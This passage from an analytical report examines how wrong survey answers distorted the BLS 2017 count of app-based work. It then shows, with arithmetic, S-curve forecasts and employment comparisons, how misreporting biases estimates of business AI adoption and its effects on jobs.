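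Some of the people who wrongly said yes found clients on Craigslist, and others had ordinary jobs at restaurants or taxi companies that took orders online. Seven people said yes to the in-person question because of their Mechanical Turk tasks, which they did entirely online.

The 31 false noes are odder, because these people were answering on Mechanical Turk, where they were doing paid tasks. Some said they did not think of this work as a job. One thought of it only after seeing Mechanical Turk in a list later in the test. Others assumed that the question did not include it, perhaps because BLS already knew they worked there. If so, the test itself caused some of the errors, which Kopp and Edgar thought likely.

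The researchers who tested the questions concluded that they generally worked but needed changes. They proposed a new introduction, more emphasis on the words "in person" and "online", and different examples. They warned that these changes were untested and might not solve the problems. BLS was short of time and money and used the revised wording without another round of tests.

Some of the new examples were broader than the old ones.

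| Question | Examples in the draft | Examples in the survey |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In person | Driving someone in your own car, taking laundry to a dry cleaner, helping to assemble furniture | Driving people in your own car, delivering something, doing household tasks or errands |
| Online | Data entry, labelling photos, translating text, other "micro-tasks" | Data entry, translating text, web or software development, graphic design |

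Few people label photos for a living, but many are graphic designers or software developers with ordinary employers. The revised online question also dropped a phrase saying the tasks usually took between a few minutes and a few hours. Data entry stayed on the list, even though several test participants with ordinary data-entry jobs had thought the question applied to them. The revision may therefore have made false yeses more likely, but only a comparison of the two versions could have confirmed this.

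### From 3.3% to 1.0%

Interviewers put the questions to more than 46,000 people, or to someone answering for them, and recorded about 1,600 as having done one or both kinds of work. BLS staff then listened to about 100 of the interviews and heard answers such as "Yes, I drive my car to work" and "Yes, I'm a graphic designer". A gravel delivery driver said yes because an app gave directions, and a receptionist said yes because the job involved booking appointments on a computer.

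These people had responded to the examples or to one part of the definition. A yes to the in-person question was correct only if the task was short, the worker did it in person, a company's website or app connected the worker directly with the customer, and the same company handled the payment. Many people said yes when only one of these was true.

Interviewers often made matters worse. When people hesitated, some interviewers repeated only the examples. A few talked people out of correct answers by asking, "but you do use a computer, don't you?" BLS had trained them for the supplement with an hour of self-study material that covered the new questions last.

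BLS could correct many of the answers because the survey had already asked people about their jobs and employers. The people who claimed to find their main job's tasks through an app included a surgeon at a large hospital, a police officer and the vice president of a major bank. A hair stylist and a railway engineer claimed to have done such work entirely online.

Five staff members listened to the details of each main job and independently judged whether the yes answer could be right. They changed it to no only if all five rejected it, or if four did and the fifth was unsure. This cut the yes answers about main jobs from 826 to 184 for in-person work and from 917 to 167 for online work.

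The team also looked for false noes. It searched for words such as "Uber", "taxi" and "freelance" in the records of people who had said no, and found about 175 people whose records contained them. Only nine of them should have said yes, even though the search had targeted the records most likely to contain mistakes.

After making these corrections and weighting the answers to represent the whole workforce, BLS estimated that 1.6 million people, or 1.0% of employed people, had done this kind of work in the survey week. The raw answers had given 5.1 million, or 3.3%.

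The false yeses also changed the picture of who did this work. Correcting them raised the share of workers whose main job was in transport and utilities from 10% to 22%, and lowered the share who worked for the government from 11% to 4%. The people whose answers BLS changed looked much more like the general workforce, as one would expect if they were describing ordinary jobs. Some of the shift comes from the correction itself, because the reviewers treated government jobs as unlikely to qualify. The workers' age and sex breakdown barely changed, so checking only those would not have revealed the error.

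Even the corrected 1.0% is uncertain. BLS kept yes answers in unclear cases, and it had job details for only about a quarter of people with second jobs and none for additional work. Those gaps would make the estimate too high. But the questions went only to employed people and covered a single week, so they missed some occasional work. *Understanding the Digital Platform Workforce in the US*, which uses a different survey, estimates that 1.6% of all adults did platform work as their primary job in the past week and that 4.4% did some in the past six months. The 1.6% is higher than BLS's figure even though it is a share of all adults, including those without jobs.

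### How BLS changed its questions

BLS concluded that it should not use the four questions again. It recommended more rounds of testing, better interviewer training, and tests on people who do not do that kind of work. Many of its test participants had been drivers, delivery workers or Mechanical Turk users, who probably understood app-based work better than a schoolteacher or a firefighter would. The Census Bureau similarly tested its AI questions mainly on businesses that had already reported using AI.

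BLS sought advice from an expert panel, which reported in 2020, and introduced a longer set of questions in 2023. The 2023 and 2025 surveys had 17 questions about platform work and related matters for a person's main job and 15 for a second job, according to the BLS *Summary of changes for 2026 Contingent Worker Supplement*. The extra questions let BLS ask about the conditions one at a time. Kaplan and Walker (2024) tested a version on 25 people, described in *Report on Cognitive Testing for the 2025 Contingent Work Supplement*. It began with a question on whether a person's work involved short-term tasks, often for different customers or employers, followed by separate questions on whether they used an app or website to get these tasks and on payment.

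Separate questions did not prevent every misunderstanding. One participant said that "even making a Whopper for a customer" could be a short-term task. Some people said they got tasks through an app because their supervisor assigned work through office software. But under the new design, anyone who makes one of these mistakes still has to answer the later questions, so BLS has more chances to exclude them.

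Examples helped in this test but did harm in 2017. This may be because "short-term tasks" describes almost any job, so mentioning handymen and food-delivery drivers narrowed the question. In 2017 the definition was already narrow, and examples such as "delivering something" made it seem wider. Examples can also narrow a question too much. In *Report on Cognitive Testing for the 2026 Contingent Worker Supplement*, Kaplan, Walker and Narine (2026) found that many people thought only the five listed kinds of work counted, including one who said, "when you start listing, that's all you see."

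This time BLS changed the wording after 17 interviews and then tested it again online with 472 people. About 43% of them did other freelance work or ordinary salaried work, so the test included many people who should have said no. The new version has an instruction to include work that is not among the examples. It also covers both the last week and the last four weeks, and includes people without a job. BLS designed it for the July 2026 survey, with 24 questions on platform work in a single section.

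BLS still does not list companies, but the version it tested asks people to name the app or website they used. Kaplan and colleagues compared these names with the earlier answers and found mostly the platforms they expected. Asking for a name lets BLS check answers without keeping a list up to date, but it does not help people who need to see a name before they remember the work, like the Mechanical Turk user in the first test. Statistics Finland found that it had to put company names in its question to get accurate answers about platform jobs, and Gallup also chose to name AI products. BLS's concern about names going out of date was reasonable too, since Austria's 2025 AI question used the outdated name Google Bard.

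The newer questions seem better, but the tests cannot show how accurate they are across the whole workforce. In December 2024, the Bureau of Labor Statistics promised figures on platform work from the 2023 survey "soon" in *Contingent jobs and alternative work arrangements*. In January 2026, its *Frequently Asked Questions About Contingent and Alternative Employment Arrangements July 2023* still gave no date for further results from that survey.

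### When each error dominates

The 2017 survey greatly overcounted app-based workers even though nearly everyone answered correctly. If the corrected figures are right, about 151.7 million employed people had not done app-based work, and the survey recorded 3.4 million of them (2.3%) as having done it. So few people had actually done the work that these false yeses outnumbered the correct ones by more than two to one.

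False noes could not have caused as large an error. If all 1.6 million app-based workers had said no, the rate would have been one percentage point too low. For internet use in South Korea, false noes could cause the larger error. If 97% of adults were online, at most 3% could wrongly say yes, but up to 97% could wrongly say no.

The laboratory tests gave some warning of this. Four of the 14 participants who had not done in-person app work said they had, an error rate of 29%. In the general population, that rate would have produced far more false reports than true ones. It looked tolerable in the laboratory because ten of the 24 participants had done the work. Fourteen people were too few to estimate the survey's error rate, but that rate needed to be far below 1% because app-based work is so rare.

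Survey error depends both on how common the technology is and on whether people understand the term more narrowly or more broadly than the survey does. The Facebook users had a narrower idea of the internet. Quartz reports that some people in poor parts of rich countries also felt that using an app was different from using the internet, which they thought required a web browser. The surgeon and the receptionist instead interpreted a narrow description broadly.

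False noes are therefore likely to outnumber false yeses when a technology is widespread but hidden inside a product that people know by another name, and false yeses are likely to be more common when the technology is rare and its description resembles something many people do. Among Mechanical Turk workers, the draft question about online tasks produced 31 false noes and four false yeses. The final version produced mostly false yeses in the general workforce. The wording had changed, but the results probably differed mainly because nearly all the Mechanical Turk workers did this kind of work and hardly anyone in the general workforce did.

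AI surveys can err in either direction. A question about any use of AI, including spam filters and route planners, resembles the internet surveys, so false noes should be the bigger problem. A question about something rarer, such as whether a small firm has developed its own AI, is closer to the 2017 survey, so false yeses should matter more. For example, a shop owner who has written standing instructions for a chatbot might say yes. The French respondents who reported seeing AI answers in search, apparently before Google had launched them in France, may be another example of false yeses about something uncommon.

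### How far the comparison with AI holds

Whether someone has been online usually has a definite answer. Facebook works over the internet, so a person who used it yesterday was online yesterday, whatever they told the interviewer. The most basic phones are a doubtful case, and Quartz thought it hard to argue that people who reach Facebook on them use the internet "in any meaningful way". But an ordinary Facebook user who denies being online is wrong, however such cases are settled.

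App-based work had no natural boundary, so BLS had to define it. Five people could then agree on whether a surgeon or a police officer met the conditions. If the same five people reviewed firms that had said yes to a question about AI, they would presumably accept a law firm that drafts contracts with ChatGPT and reject a café whose only software was an ordinary till. They would have more trouble with a shop that forecasts its sales with a regression, since official definitions disagree on whether that is AI. They could not correct the shop's answer until someone chose a definition, and a different choice would change the usage rate even if no firm had made a mistake.

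The earlier surveys are therefore a good guide to errors about products that are clearly AI, such as a chatbot that runs on a language model, but a poorer guide to borderline cases such as regressions and chess programs. RSS is probably the closest of the three cases to embedded AI. Ipsos could tell whether an item on someone's start page was an RSS feed, but that did not settle whether reading it should count as using RSS.

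AI surveys also rarely collect the details that made the 2017 correction possible. BLS could reject the surgeon's answer because it already had the surgeon's job on record. *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (Beech, 2026) describes US federal surveys of firms' AI adoption as inconsistent and often limited to yes-or-no questions. If a firm reports only that it uses AI, analysts have no similar detail to check the answer against.

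## How wrong answers distort adoption levels, trends and forecasts

Even when analysts can't check individual answers, they can use simple arithmetic to calculate how far wrong answers can move a usage rate. They can also work out which conclusions hold when the exact error rates are unknown.

### The observed rate and the true rate

The calculation uses four shares:

- *p* is the true usage rate, under the survey's definition of AI use.
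- *s* is the share of users who say yes.
- *f* is the share of non-users who say yes.
- *q* is the usage rate that the survey records.

Yes answers come from two groups. Users who say yes make up *p* × *s* of the population, and non-users who say yes make up (1 − *p*) × *f*. Adding them gives the observed rate:

*q* = *p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

Suppose that 200 out of 1,000 people use AI, and that 70% of users and 5% of non-users say they do. The survey would record 140 correct yeses and 40 false ones, giving an adoption rate of 18%. That is close to the true rate of 20%, although 100 people gave the wrong answer.

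Users who tick "do not know" also lower *s* if the survey keeps them in the total, as the BTOS does. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reports that 13.9% of businesses ticked it after the question began to refer to "Super Intelligence", up from 10% or 11% in late 2025. Nobody has established that the new name caused the rise.

Rearranging the formula gives the true rate:

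*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

In the example, (18 − 5) / (70 − 5) gives 20%, the true rate. Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen correction. To use it, an analyst needs *s* and *f* for the same question, population and period, and *s* must be larger than *f*. A yes-or-no question provides neither value, so both have to come from a second source on the same people, such as usage logs or a detailed follow-up interview.

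Without that source, the same observed rate could come from very different true rates. The table applies some invented error rates to the BTOS figure of 18% for late 2025.

| Users who say yes (*s*) | Non-users who say yes (*f*) | True rate (*p*) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 10% | 10% |
| 100% | 0% | 18% |
| 70% | 5% | 20% |
| 50% | 2% | 33% |
| 50% | 0% | 36% |

Correcting a survey with error rates from a different group can make the estimate worse. In the laboratory tests of the 2017 questions, 29% of the participants who had not done in-person app work said they had. If *f* had been that high in the full survey, the recorded rate of 3.3% would have given a corrected estimate below zero. *Enhanced Inference for Finite Population Sampling-Based Prevalence Estimation with Misclassification Errors* (2023) describes a milder case in simulated health studies. When a condition was rare and the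 sample small, the observed rate sometimes fell below the false-positive rate, and the corrected estimate had to be set to zero.

Error rates can also differ between groups in the same survey. *Estimating Program Participation with Partial Validation* (2025) therefore lets the rates of false positives and false negatives vary with people's characteristics when it analyses self-reported participation in a programme. Suppose half the firms in each of two industries use AI. If 80% of users say yes in one industry and 40% in the other, and no non-users say yes, the survey will record adoption rates of 40% and 20% and show a gap that doesn't exist.

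### Rare and common technologies

Suppose 1% of people use a technology, and 90% of users and 2.5% of non-users say yes when asked if they use it. These numbers are close to those for app-based work in 2017. In a population of 10,000, 90 of the 100 users say yes, and so do about 248 of the 9,900 non-users. The observed rate is 3.4%, and nearly three quarters of the yes answers are false.

False yeses have so much influence here because almost everyone is a non-user. People who measure harmful posts on social media face the same problem. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) calculates that if one post in 1,000 breaks the rules, and an automated labeller wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others, about half of the flagged posts will be false alarms.

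If the technology spreads and the error rates stay the same, the survey goes from overstating use to understating it.

| True rate | Observed rate |
| --- | --- |
| 1% | 3.4% |
| 20% | 20% |
| 60% | 55% |

The two kinds of error cancel out when the true rate equals *f* / (1 − *s* + *f*), which is 20% here. The observed rate is too high when the true rate is below that point and too low when it is above.

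### When measured growth is real growth

Changes are easier to measure than levels. If *s* and *f* are the same in two surveys, the false yeses largely cancel when one rate is subtracted from the other:

*q*₂ − *q*₁ = (*s* − *f*) × (*p*₂ − *p*₁)

*Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on safety models for drug discovery, derives the same result for a comparison of two samples. In a survey where 60% of AI users and no non-users say they use AI, a true ten-point rise in adoption appears as a six-point rise. The survey understates the rise but correctly shows its direction and the timing of any acceleration.

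Percentage growth is even more robust if false yeses are rare, because *s* then cancels out. A true rise from 20% to 40% might appear as a rise from 10% to 20%, but the rate doubles either way. False yeses make measured growth too low. In the rare-technology example, if true use doubled from 1% to 2%, the observed rate would rise only from 3.4% to about 4.3%, or by about a quarter.

All of this depends on stable error rates. Suppose that half of workers use AI throughout, and that 2% of non-users say they use it. At first only 40% of users say they use it, because the rest don't think of their software as AI. Two years later 70% do. The observed rate climbs from 21% to 36%, although the share of workers using AI hasn't changed. The change in what people call AI could have this effect on real surveys.

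When few firms use AI, a change in how non-users answer moves the observed rate more than an equal change in how users answer. If 10% of firms use AI, a five-point rise in *f*, perhaps because executives want to seem modern, adds 4.5 points to the observed rate, while a five-point rise in *s* adds only half a point.

The BTOS rate rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026 with no change in the question's wording. If actual use had stayed flat and there were no false yeses, *s* would have had to rise by 42%, for instance from 60% to 85%, in less than eleven months, which is hard to believe. A rise from 60% to 65% is more plausible and would account for about a fifth of the increase.

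Payment records provide a check on survey results. The spending platform Ramp counts a business as an adopter if it pays for an AI product or service during the month. St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that this rate jumped after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 and has risen steadily since. The rate doesn't rely on survey answers, so a change in what people mean by "AI" can't directly affect it. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) gives the September 2026 rate as 55.9% and notes that it covers only Ramp's customers and can miss free tools. The rate supports the conclusion that AI use has grown, but it provides little information about how many firms in the whole economy use AI.

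### How an S-curve magnifies the error

New technologies often spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they run out of new users. Forecasters commonly describe this with a logistic function, or S-curve:

*p*(*t*) = *L* / (1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *t*₀)))

Here *L* is the ceiling, *k* is the speed and *t*₀ is the date when use is halfway to the ceiling. If the ceiling is 100%, the odds of being a user (users divided by non-users) grow by the same factor every year, which makes the curve easy to fit by hand.

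If true use rises from 20% to 40% in a year, but only half of users say yes and no non-users do, the survey records a rise from 10% to 20%.

1. The true odds go from 0.25 to 0.67, a factor of 2.67. They need to grow by a further factor of 1.5 to reach 1, which is the halfway point. At the same speed, this takes 0.4 years.
2. The observed odds go from 0.11 to 0.25, a factor of 2.25. They need to grow by a further factor of 4, which takes 1.7 years.

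A forecaster who fits the observed data therefore expects the halfway point more than a year too late. The false noes halved the measured level but did not change its percentage growth, and the forecast depends on both. The mistake also takes a while to become obvious.

| Years after the second survey | True use | Survey rate | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| 0.4 | 50% | 25% | 26% |
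| 1 | 64% | 32% | 36% |
| 1.7 | 78% | 39% | 50% |

After five months, the forecast is within a percentage point of the next survey, so the forecaster has reason to think it is accurate, even though true use is nearly twice as high. By the time the forecast reaches 50%, it is below true use but above the survey result.

The mistake comes from using the wrong ceiling. If only half of users ever say yes, the survey rate can't pass 50%, and fitting a curve with that ceiling gives the correct answer of 0.4 years. More generally, as true use goes from 0% to 100%, the survey rate goes from *f* to *s*. But two early readings are consistent with almost any ceiling. With a ceiling of 30%, the same readings of 10% and 20% would put the halfway point half a year in the past.

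The BTOS readings for November 2025 and October 2026 leave just as much room for error. The table is based on a curve fitted through those two readings, assuming that no firm wrongly reports using AI and that all firms eventually use it.

| Users who say yes | True use, October 2026 | Half of firms use AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 25% | End of 2028 |
| 75% | 33% | Early 2028 |
| 50% | 49% | October 2026 |

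Uncertainty about wrong answers alone moves the projected date by more than two years. These projections are not serious forecasts, since nobody knows whether every firm will eventually use AI.

### The claim that AI was spreading slowly

The first BTOS estimate of AI use by firms, in September 2023, was 3.7%, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026). The rate was still only 7% early in 2025. Several early papers took these low rates as a sign of slow diffusion among firms, according to the St. Louis Fed. Bick and colleagues cite three papers that found low use by firms compared with workers, including one by Bick, Blandin and Deming themselves.

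The old question covered only AI use in production, so most of the firms that said no were probably right. The error came from readers treating the answers as a measure of any AI use. When the answers are read that way, *s* is the share of AI-using firms that use it in production, which is low even if every firm answers correctly.

The correction depends heavily on where *s* comes from. In the EU it is about 21%, which would put the American rate of any use at about a third, in line with Bick and colleagues' projection. In the BTOS, the rate rose from about 10% just before the rewording to 17.3% just after. If every firm that said yes to the old question would also have said yes to the new one, *s* was about 58%, and the rate of any use in early 2025 was about 12%. Both calculations show that 7% was too low as a measure of any use, but the EU value of *s* multiplies it by almost five, while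 the BTOS value nearly doubles it.

The narrow conclusion that few firms used AI in production still holds. Most American firms also probably did not use AI for any purpose in October 2026, as far as respondents could be expected to know. In an article for the Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank, Goldschlag called diffusion "quite low" in many sectors even under the new wording, noting that more than six in ten firms in the information sector did not report using AI for anything. Across all sectors, 24.6% of firms reported using AI in October 2026. A majority could have been using it only if fewer than half of users said yes, and false yeses would make a majority even less likely.

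The claim about speed has less support. The adoption rate measured with the old question nearly tripled in about two years. Bick and colleagues found that adoption in Europe was roughly flat from 2021 to 2023 and then more than doubled, though the new item on the European list in 2025 may have contributed to the increase. Adoption is normally low early in an S-curve, so a low level is little evidence of how fast the technology is spreading.

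A similar claim appeared in September 2025, when the investment firm Apollo Global Management published a chart titled "AI Adoption Rate Trending Down for Large Companies". In Willison's reconstruction, the rate for firms with at least 250 employees fell from about 14% in July to 12% in August. Allen's figures imply that only about 440 such firms respond in each round, so even an average of six rounds has a margin of error of more than a point. By October 2026 the average had reached 40.7%. The new wording explains part of that increase, but about ten points of it came after February 2026, while the wording stayed the same.

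### Growth across the series break

The AI use rate in the BTOS more than doubled in a year, from about 10% in October 2025 to 24.6% in October 2026. Half of that rise appeared in the few weeks when the survey's wording changed. Only the half that came afterwards can support a claim about growth.

Comparing the pace of growth before and after the break is also risky. In the last year of the old question, the rate rose by 3.9 percentage points, or 68%. Under the new question, it rose at an annual pace of about eight points, or roughly 50%. The pace therefore roughly doubled in percentage points but slowed in percentage terms. Neither comparison is sound, because the two questions cover different activities and the broader one produces larger changes in points. On an S-curve with a ceiling of 100%, the two speeds are nearly the same.

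The old series can still show whether adoption sped up before the break. Poleg, in *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed*, fitted two straight lines to it and found that the trend steepened from 1.2 to 4.4 points a year around August 2024. Goldschlag puts the change in early 2025. Poleg found the date by searching the data, and warns that the usual significance tests don't apply to such a search. The date is therefore uncertain, but changes in how people answered the same question are unlikely to explain the acceleration itself.

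Mixing sources creates the same problem as a series break. Benaich cites the BTOS rate of 19.8% for May 2026 alongside Ramp's 55.9% for September and a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, in which nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisations regularly used AI. More than a third of the McKinsey respondents worked at organisations with over $1 billion in revenue. A chart of these figures in date order would show a sharp rise in AI adoption over the summer, but only because the source had changed.

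### Firms' own expectations

The BTOS also asks businesses whether they expect to use AI in the next six months. Under the old wording, the answers were good predictions. Allen reports that about 9% of firms expected to use AI at the beginning of 2025, and that the actual rate reached that level by the end of June. Goldschlag found that expectations began to rise in August 2024, while current use was still following its earlier trend, and that they correctly predicted the faster growth of early 2025.

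In October 2025, 10% of businesses used AI in production and 14% expected to within six months, according to *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026). These were the last expectations collected under the old wording, and they can't be checked because the survey question had changed by April.

The first expectations under the new wording can be checked against Kent Applied's record of later readings.

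| When firms answered | Use at the time | Expected in six months | Recorded about six months later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mid-November 2025 | 17.3% | About 21% | 20.6% |
| November 2025 to January 2026 | 18% | 22% | About 21% |

The first forecast comes from Goldschlag's estimate of a four-point rise, and the second from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. Both were slightly too high, which is to be expected because the question about future use covers six months and the question about current use covers two weeks. A firm that uses AI only occasionally could correctly answer yes about future use and no about current use.

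The forecasts are impressively accurate about future survey rates, but not necessarily about true use. The same sort of manager answers both questions with the same idea of AI, so one who doesn't count invoice-reading software today won't count it in six months either. If only half of AI users said yes throughout, a correctly predicted rise in the survey rate from 17% to 21% would correspond to a true rise from 34% to 42%.

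The forecasts for individual sectors are also less reliable than the national ones. Manufacturing, wholesale trade and education expected gains of five or six percentage points, and professional services and finance expected about three. Goldschlag puts the standard errors of the sector rates at one to three points, so a three-point rise is hard to distinguish from no rise.

### Comparisons with the computer and the internet

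Bick and colleagues modelled their question to workers on one about computers used in US government surveys between 1984 and 2003, so the results can be compared. Goldschlag puts the share of employed adults who used a computer at work at 24.6% in 1984, three years after IBM released its personal computer, and 49.8% in 1997. Generative AI reached 41% of workers in November 2025, three years after the release of ChatGPT.

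Generative AI's lead could disappear only if enough non-users wrongly said yes. Even if every user said yes, about 22% of non-users would have had to say yes too for the true rate to be only 24.6%. That seems far too many for a question that defines generative AI and names ChatGPT. If some users said no, that share would have to be higher. The 1984 question covered computers of any kind, so it may have counted people who worked at the terminals of older machines. If it did, personal computer adoption started more slowly than the 1984 figure suggests.

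Bick and colleagues regard their AI adoption rates as a lower bound, since people may not count AI they barely notice, such as summaries in search results. This is reasonable as long as false yeses are rarer than false noes, which the survey doesn't test. But the conclusion that generative AI reached workers faster than the computer did doesn't depend on the rates being a lower bound.

The comparison can't show that workers came to rely on generative AI faster than on computers. Only 12% used generative AI every day in November 2025. The computer figures that Goldschlag quotes don't measure how often people used one, but someone with a computer on their desk in 1984 may well have spent hours at it. Generative AI was also easier to adopt, because most of its users already had a device and an internet connection, whereas an employer in 1984 had to buy the machine.

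Wrong answers in older internet surveys can also distort comparisons with AI. In the United States, the number of people who use the internet but say they don't is too small to matter. In Kenya, up to a quarter of adults may have been online without saying so in 2018. An uncorrected internet adoption curve for Kenya would be too low, which would make AI seem to spread faster relative to the internet than it really did.

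Some historical comparisons mix different measures. Goldschlag notes that electricity rose from 9% of manufacturing horsepower in 1909 to 53% in 1929, and that 12% of manufacturing plants used robots in 2021, sixty years after the first industrial robot. A factory with one electric motor would have counted fully in a survey of electricity users, but it added little to electricity's share of horsepower. Comparing the share of firms that use any AI with electricity's share of horsepower therefore makes AI adoption look faster than it is. The choice of technology also matters, since social media use among US adults rose from 5% to over 40% in five years.

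### Forecasts built on survey rates

Some forecasts use survey rates to set the shape of a logistic (S-shaped) adoption curve. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, do this to estimate how exposed 236 occupations will be to AI agents, systems that carry out whole workflows. For each occupation, they combine the importance of its tasks, AI's ability to do them and how far AI can do them without handing over to a person, then multiply the result by the region's adoption curve. They project that 93.2% of these occupations will pass their moderate-risk threshold, a score of 0.35, in the San Francisco Bay Area by 2030.

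The curve rests on several assumptions:

- Adoption eventually reaches 92% in the Bay Area, 85% in Seattle, Austin and Boston, and 78% in New York.
- The halfway dates fall between early 2024 and late 2025. In support of these dates, Gupta and Kumar cite a McKinsey figure for mid-2025, when 62% of enterprises were trying out AI agents.
- The speed, *k*, is 0.85 in the Bay Area. This lies between 0.25, from a curve fitted to nine yearly McKinsey readings on AI in general, and about 2.1, from a projection by the research firm Gartner.

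The second assumption is the weakest, because an enterprise that is experimenting with an agent may never use it regularly. Counting experiments as adoption is equivalent to a high *f*.

The headline 93.2% depends largely on the assumed speed. At a speed of 0.85, adoption in the Bay Area is about 91% at the start of 2030. At 0.25, the only one of the two limits that comes from a survey, it is about 74%. The adoption rate multiplies every score, so using 0.25 would lower them all by nearly a fifth. Credit analysts, judges and sustainability specialists, whom Gupta and Kumar single out with scores of 0.43 to 0.47, would drop to between 0.35 and 0.38. Occupations that scored from 0.35 up to about 0.43 would no longer pass the threshold.

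*The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) objects to fixed ceilings. It argues that a single S-curve underestimates adoption when the technology keeps improving, because each wave of new abilities raises the ceiling. It uses three overlapping curves instead, for older machine learning, generative and agentic AI, and autonomous AI. This is a fair point about real adoption, since AI agents have opened up uses that early chatbots could not serve. But each curve needs its own ceiling, speed and midpoint, so there are nine numbers to estimate, and a few years of survey data aren't enough to determine even one ceiling. If a survey rate levelled off at 50%, a forecaster could not tell from the rate alone whether one wave had ended before the next began, or whether everyone was using AI and half of them were answering no.

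Expert forecasts don't rely on a fitted curve, but a survey still measures the outcome. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) asked experts what share of US work hours generative AI would assist. The median forecast was 18% in 2030, up from about 4% in November 2024, but the experts disagreed widely. Manifold's *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*, a small prediction market on the same question, shows just as much uncertainty. It gives a 31% chance to a result below 15% and a 20% chance to outcomes outside its listed ranges, which stop at 50%.

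A future edition of the St. Louis Fed's worker survey, or a similar study, will settle the question. The experts are therefore predicting what workers will report in 2030, when much of the generative AI they use may be built into office software. If workers count only the time they spend with a chatbot, the recorded share could stay well below 18% even if AI helps with far more of their work.

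## What usage errors do to claims about jobs and productivity

Studies of AI and employment often compare workers or firms that say they use AI with those that say they don't. When some answers are wrong, each group includes some who belong in the other, and the difference between the groups is usually smaller than AI's true effect. But this holds only if the wrong answers are unrelated to how the workers or firms would have done without AI. If firms that are already cutting jobs are quicker to say they use AI, AI can appear to reduce employment even when it has no effect.

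### How wrong answers shrink a difference

Suppose AI lowers employment by 5% at every firm that uses it. A survey covers 1,000 firms, of which 500 use AI. Half of the users report using it, and so do 2% of the non-users.

- The 260 firms that say yes include 250 users, or 96%. Employment in this group falls by 4.8% on average.
- The 740 firms that say no also include 250 users, or 34%. Employment in this group falls by 1.7%.

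The survey therefore shows a fall of 3.1% instead of 5%. In general:

measured effect = true effect × [P(user | yes) − P(user | no)]

P(user | yes) is the share of people who say yes who actually use AI, and P(user | no) is the share of people who say no who actually use it. The difference in brackets is about 0.62 here. It would be 1 if every answer were right, and 0 if users and non-users were equally likely to say yes.

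The same error rates do more damage when AI is very rare or very common.

| True usage rate | Users among "yes" | Users among "no" | Factor | A 5% fall appears as |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 20% | 0.5% | 0.20 | 1.0% |
| 10% | 74% | 5% | 0.68 | 3.4% |
| 50% | 96% | 34% | 0.62 | 3.1% |
| 90% | over 99% | 82% | 0.17 | 0.9% |

When few firms use AI, the "yes" group consists largely of non-users who answered wrongly. Once nearly all firms use it, the "no" group is largely users who answered wrongly, with hardly any real non-users left to compare with. So surveys may get worse at detecting AI's effects as it spreads, even if people answer just as accurately as before. A very broad definition of AI also leaves hardly any non-users. Under Gallup's list of everyday products, for example, 99% of US adults counted as users.

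Errors like these can't create an effect where none exists, and they can't reverse one as long as users are more likely than non-users to say they use AI. But they make a finding of no effect less conclusive. If the errors shrink the measured effect to 0.62 of its true size and a study rules out a measured effect of more than 2%, a true effect of up to 3.2% is still possible.

### When the errors depend on the outcome

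The formula relies on two unsafe assumptions: that AI has affected the users who say no as much as those who say yes, and that employment in the two groups would have followed the same path without AI.

People who notice their AI use may be the heaviest users. In the same 1,000 firms, suppose that employment falls by 8% at 250 heavy users and by 2% at 250 light users, which still averages 5%. If all the heavy users report using AI and none of the light users do, the survey shows a fall of 7.0%, which is higher than the average for all users but lower than the fall at heavy users.

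Firms that are cutting staff may also be more willing to credit AI. Suppose that AI has no effect on employment, but a fifth of firms, users and non-users alike, cut their staff by 10% because of weak sales. Among AI users, 80% of the firms cutting staff say they use AI, compared with 42.5% of the others. Overall, half of the users and 2% of the non-users say yes. Yet the survey shows employment falling by 1.6 percentage points more at firms that say yes than at firms that say no. The overall error rates are the same as in the first example, so knowing them would not reveal the problem.

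An executive might well prefer to blame redundancies on new technology rather than poor sales, which would exaggerate the job losses linked to AI. Growing firms may be just as keen to present themselves as AI users, which would hide such losses. There seems to be no direct evidence of how often either happens.

### Firms' own accounts of job losses

The BTOS supplement of late 2025 and early 2026 asked businesses whether AI had changed their employment. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, only 2% of firms reported a decrease. Goldschlag adds that more than 95% reported no effect and the rest split about evenly between increases and decreases.

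Executives gave similar answers in the four-country survey reported in Yotzov and colleagues' *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (NBER, 2026). More than 90% saw no effect on employment over the previous three years, and 89% saw none on labour productivity. The share of firms using AI was 18% in one survey and 69% in the other, but few firms in either noticed an effect on jobs. The definition of a user therefore probably matters little to this result.

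Wrong answers about use could still hide some job losses. If accounting software has replaced a clerk but the manager doesn't think of the software as AI, the manager won't report an AI-related job cut. If half of all AI-using firms overlook their use in this way, and they have cut jobs as often as the others, the share of firms with AI-related job cuts would rise from 2% to 4%, which is still small.

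A harder problem is that respondents have to guess what employment would have been without AI. Goldschlag expects their guesses to get worse over time, because a firm that has used AI for years will also have made other investments around it, and nobody will be able to separate their effects from AI's.

The supplement also shows that the link between AI and job cuts depends on which kind of use researchers count. Firms that used AI in more business functions, or had invested more in operations to support it, were more likely to report falling employment. After accounting for both factors, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found no significant link between job cuts and workers' use of AI in their tasks.

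A sensible economic explanation is that most firms use AI to help staff with existing work. A company that redesigns its customer service around AI may need fewer people, while one whose staff use a chatbot to edit their letters probably needs as many as before. About 66% of AI-using firms used it only to assist with tasks, and among those that had replaced tasks, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 71% had replaced only a small number.

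But the same person reported both the AI use and the employment change on the same form. A manager who blames AI for job cuts has probably thought about where the firm uses it, and so may tick more functions. Matching the answers to payroll records would verify the employment changes, but not how widely the firms used AI.

### The Danish surveys

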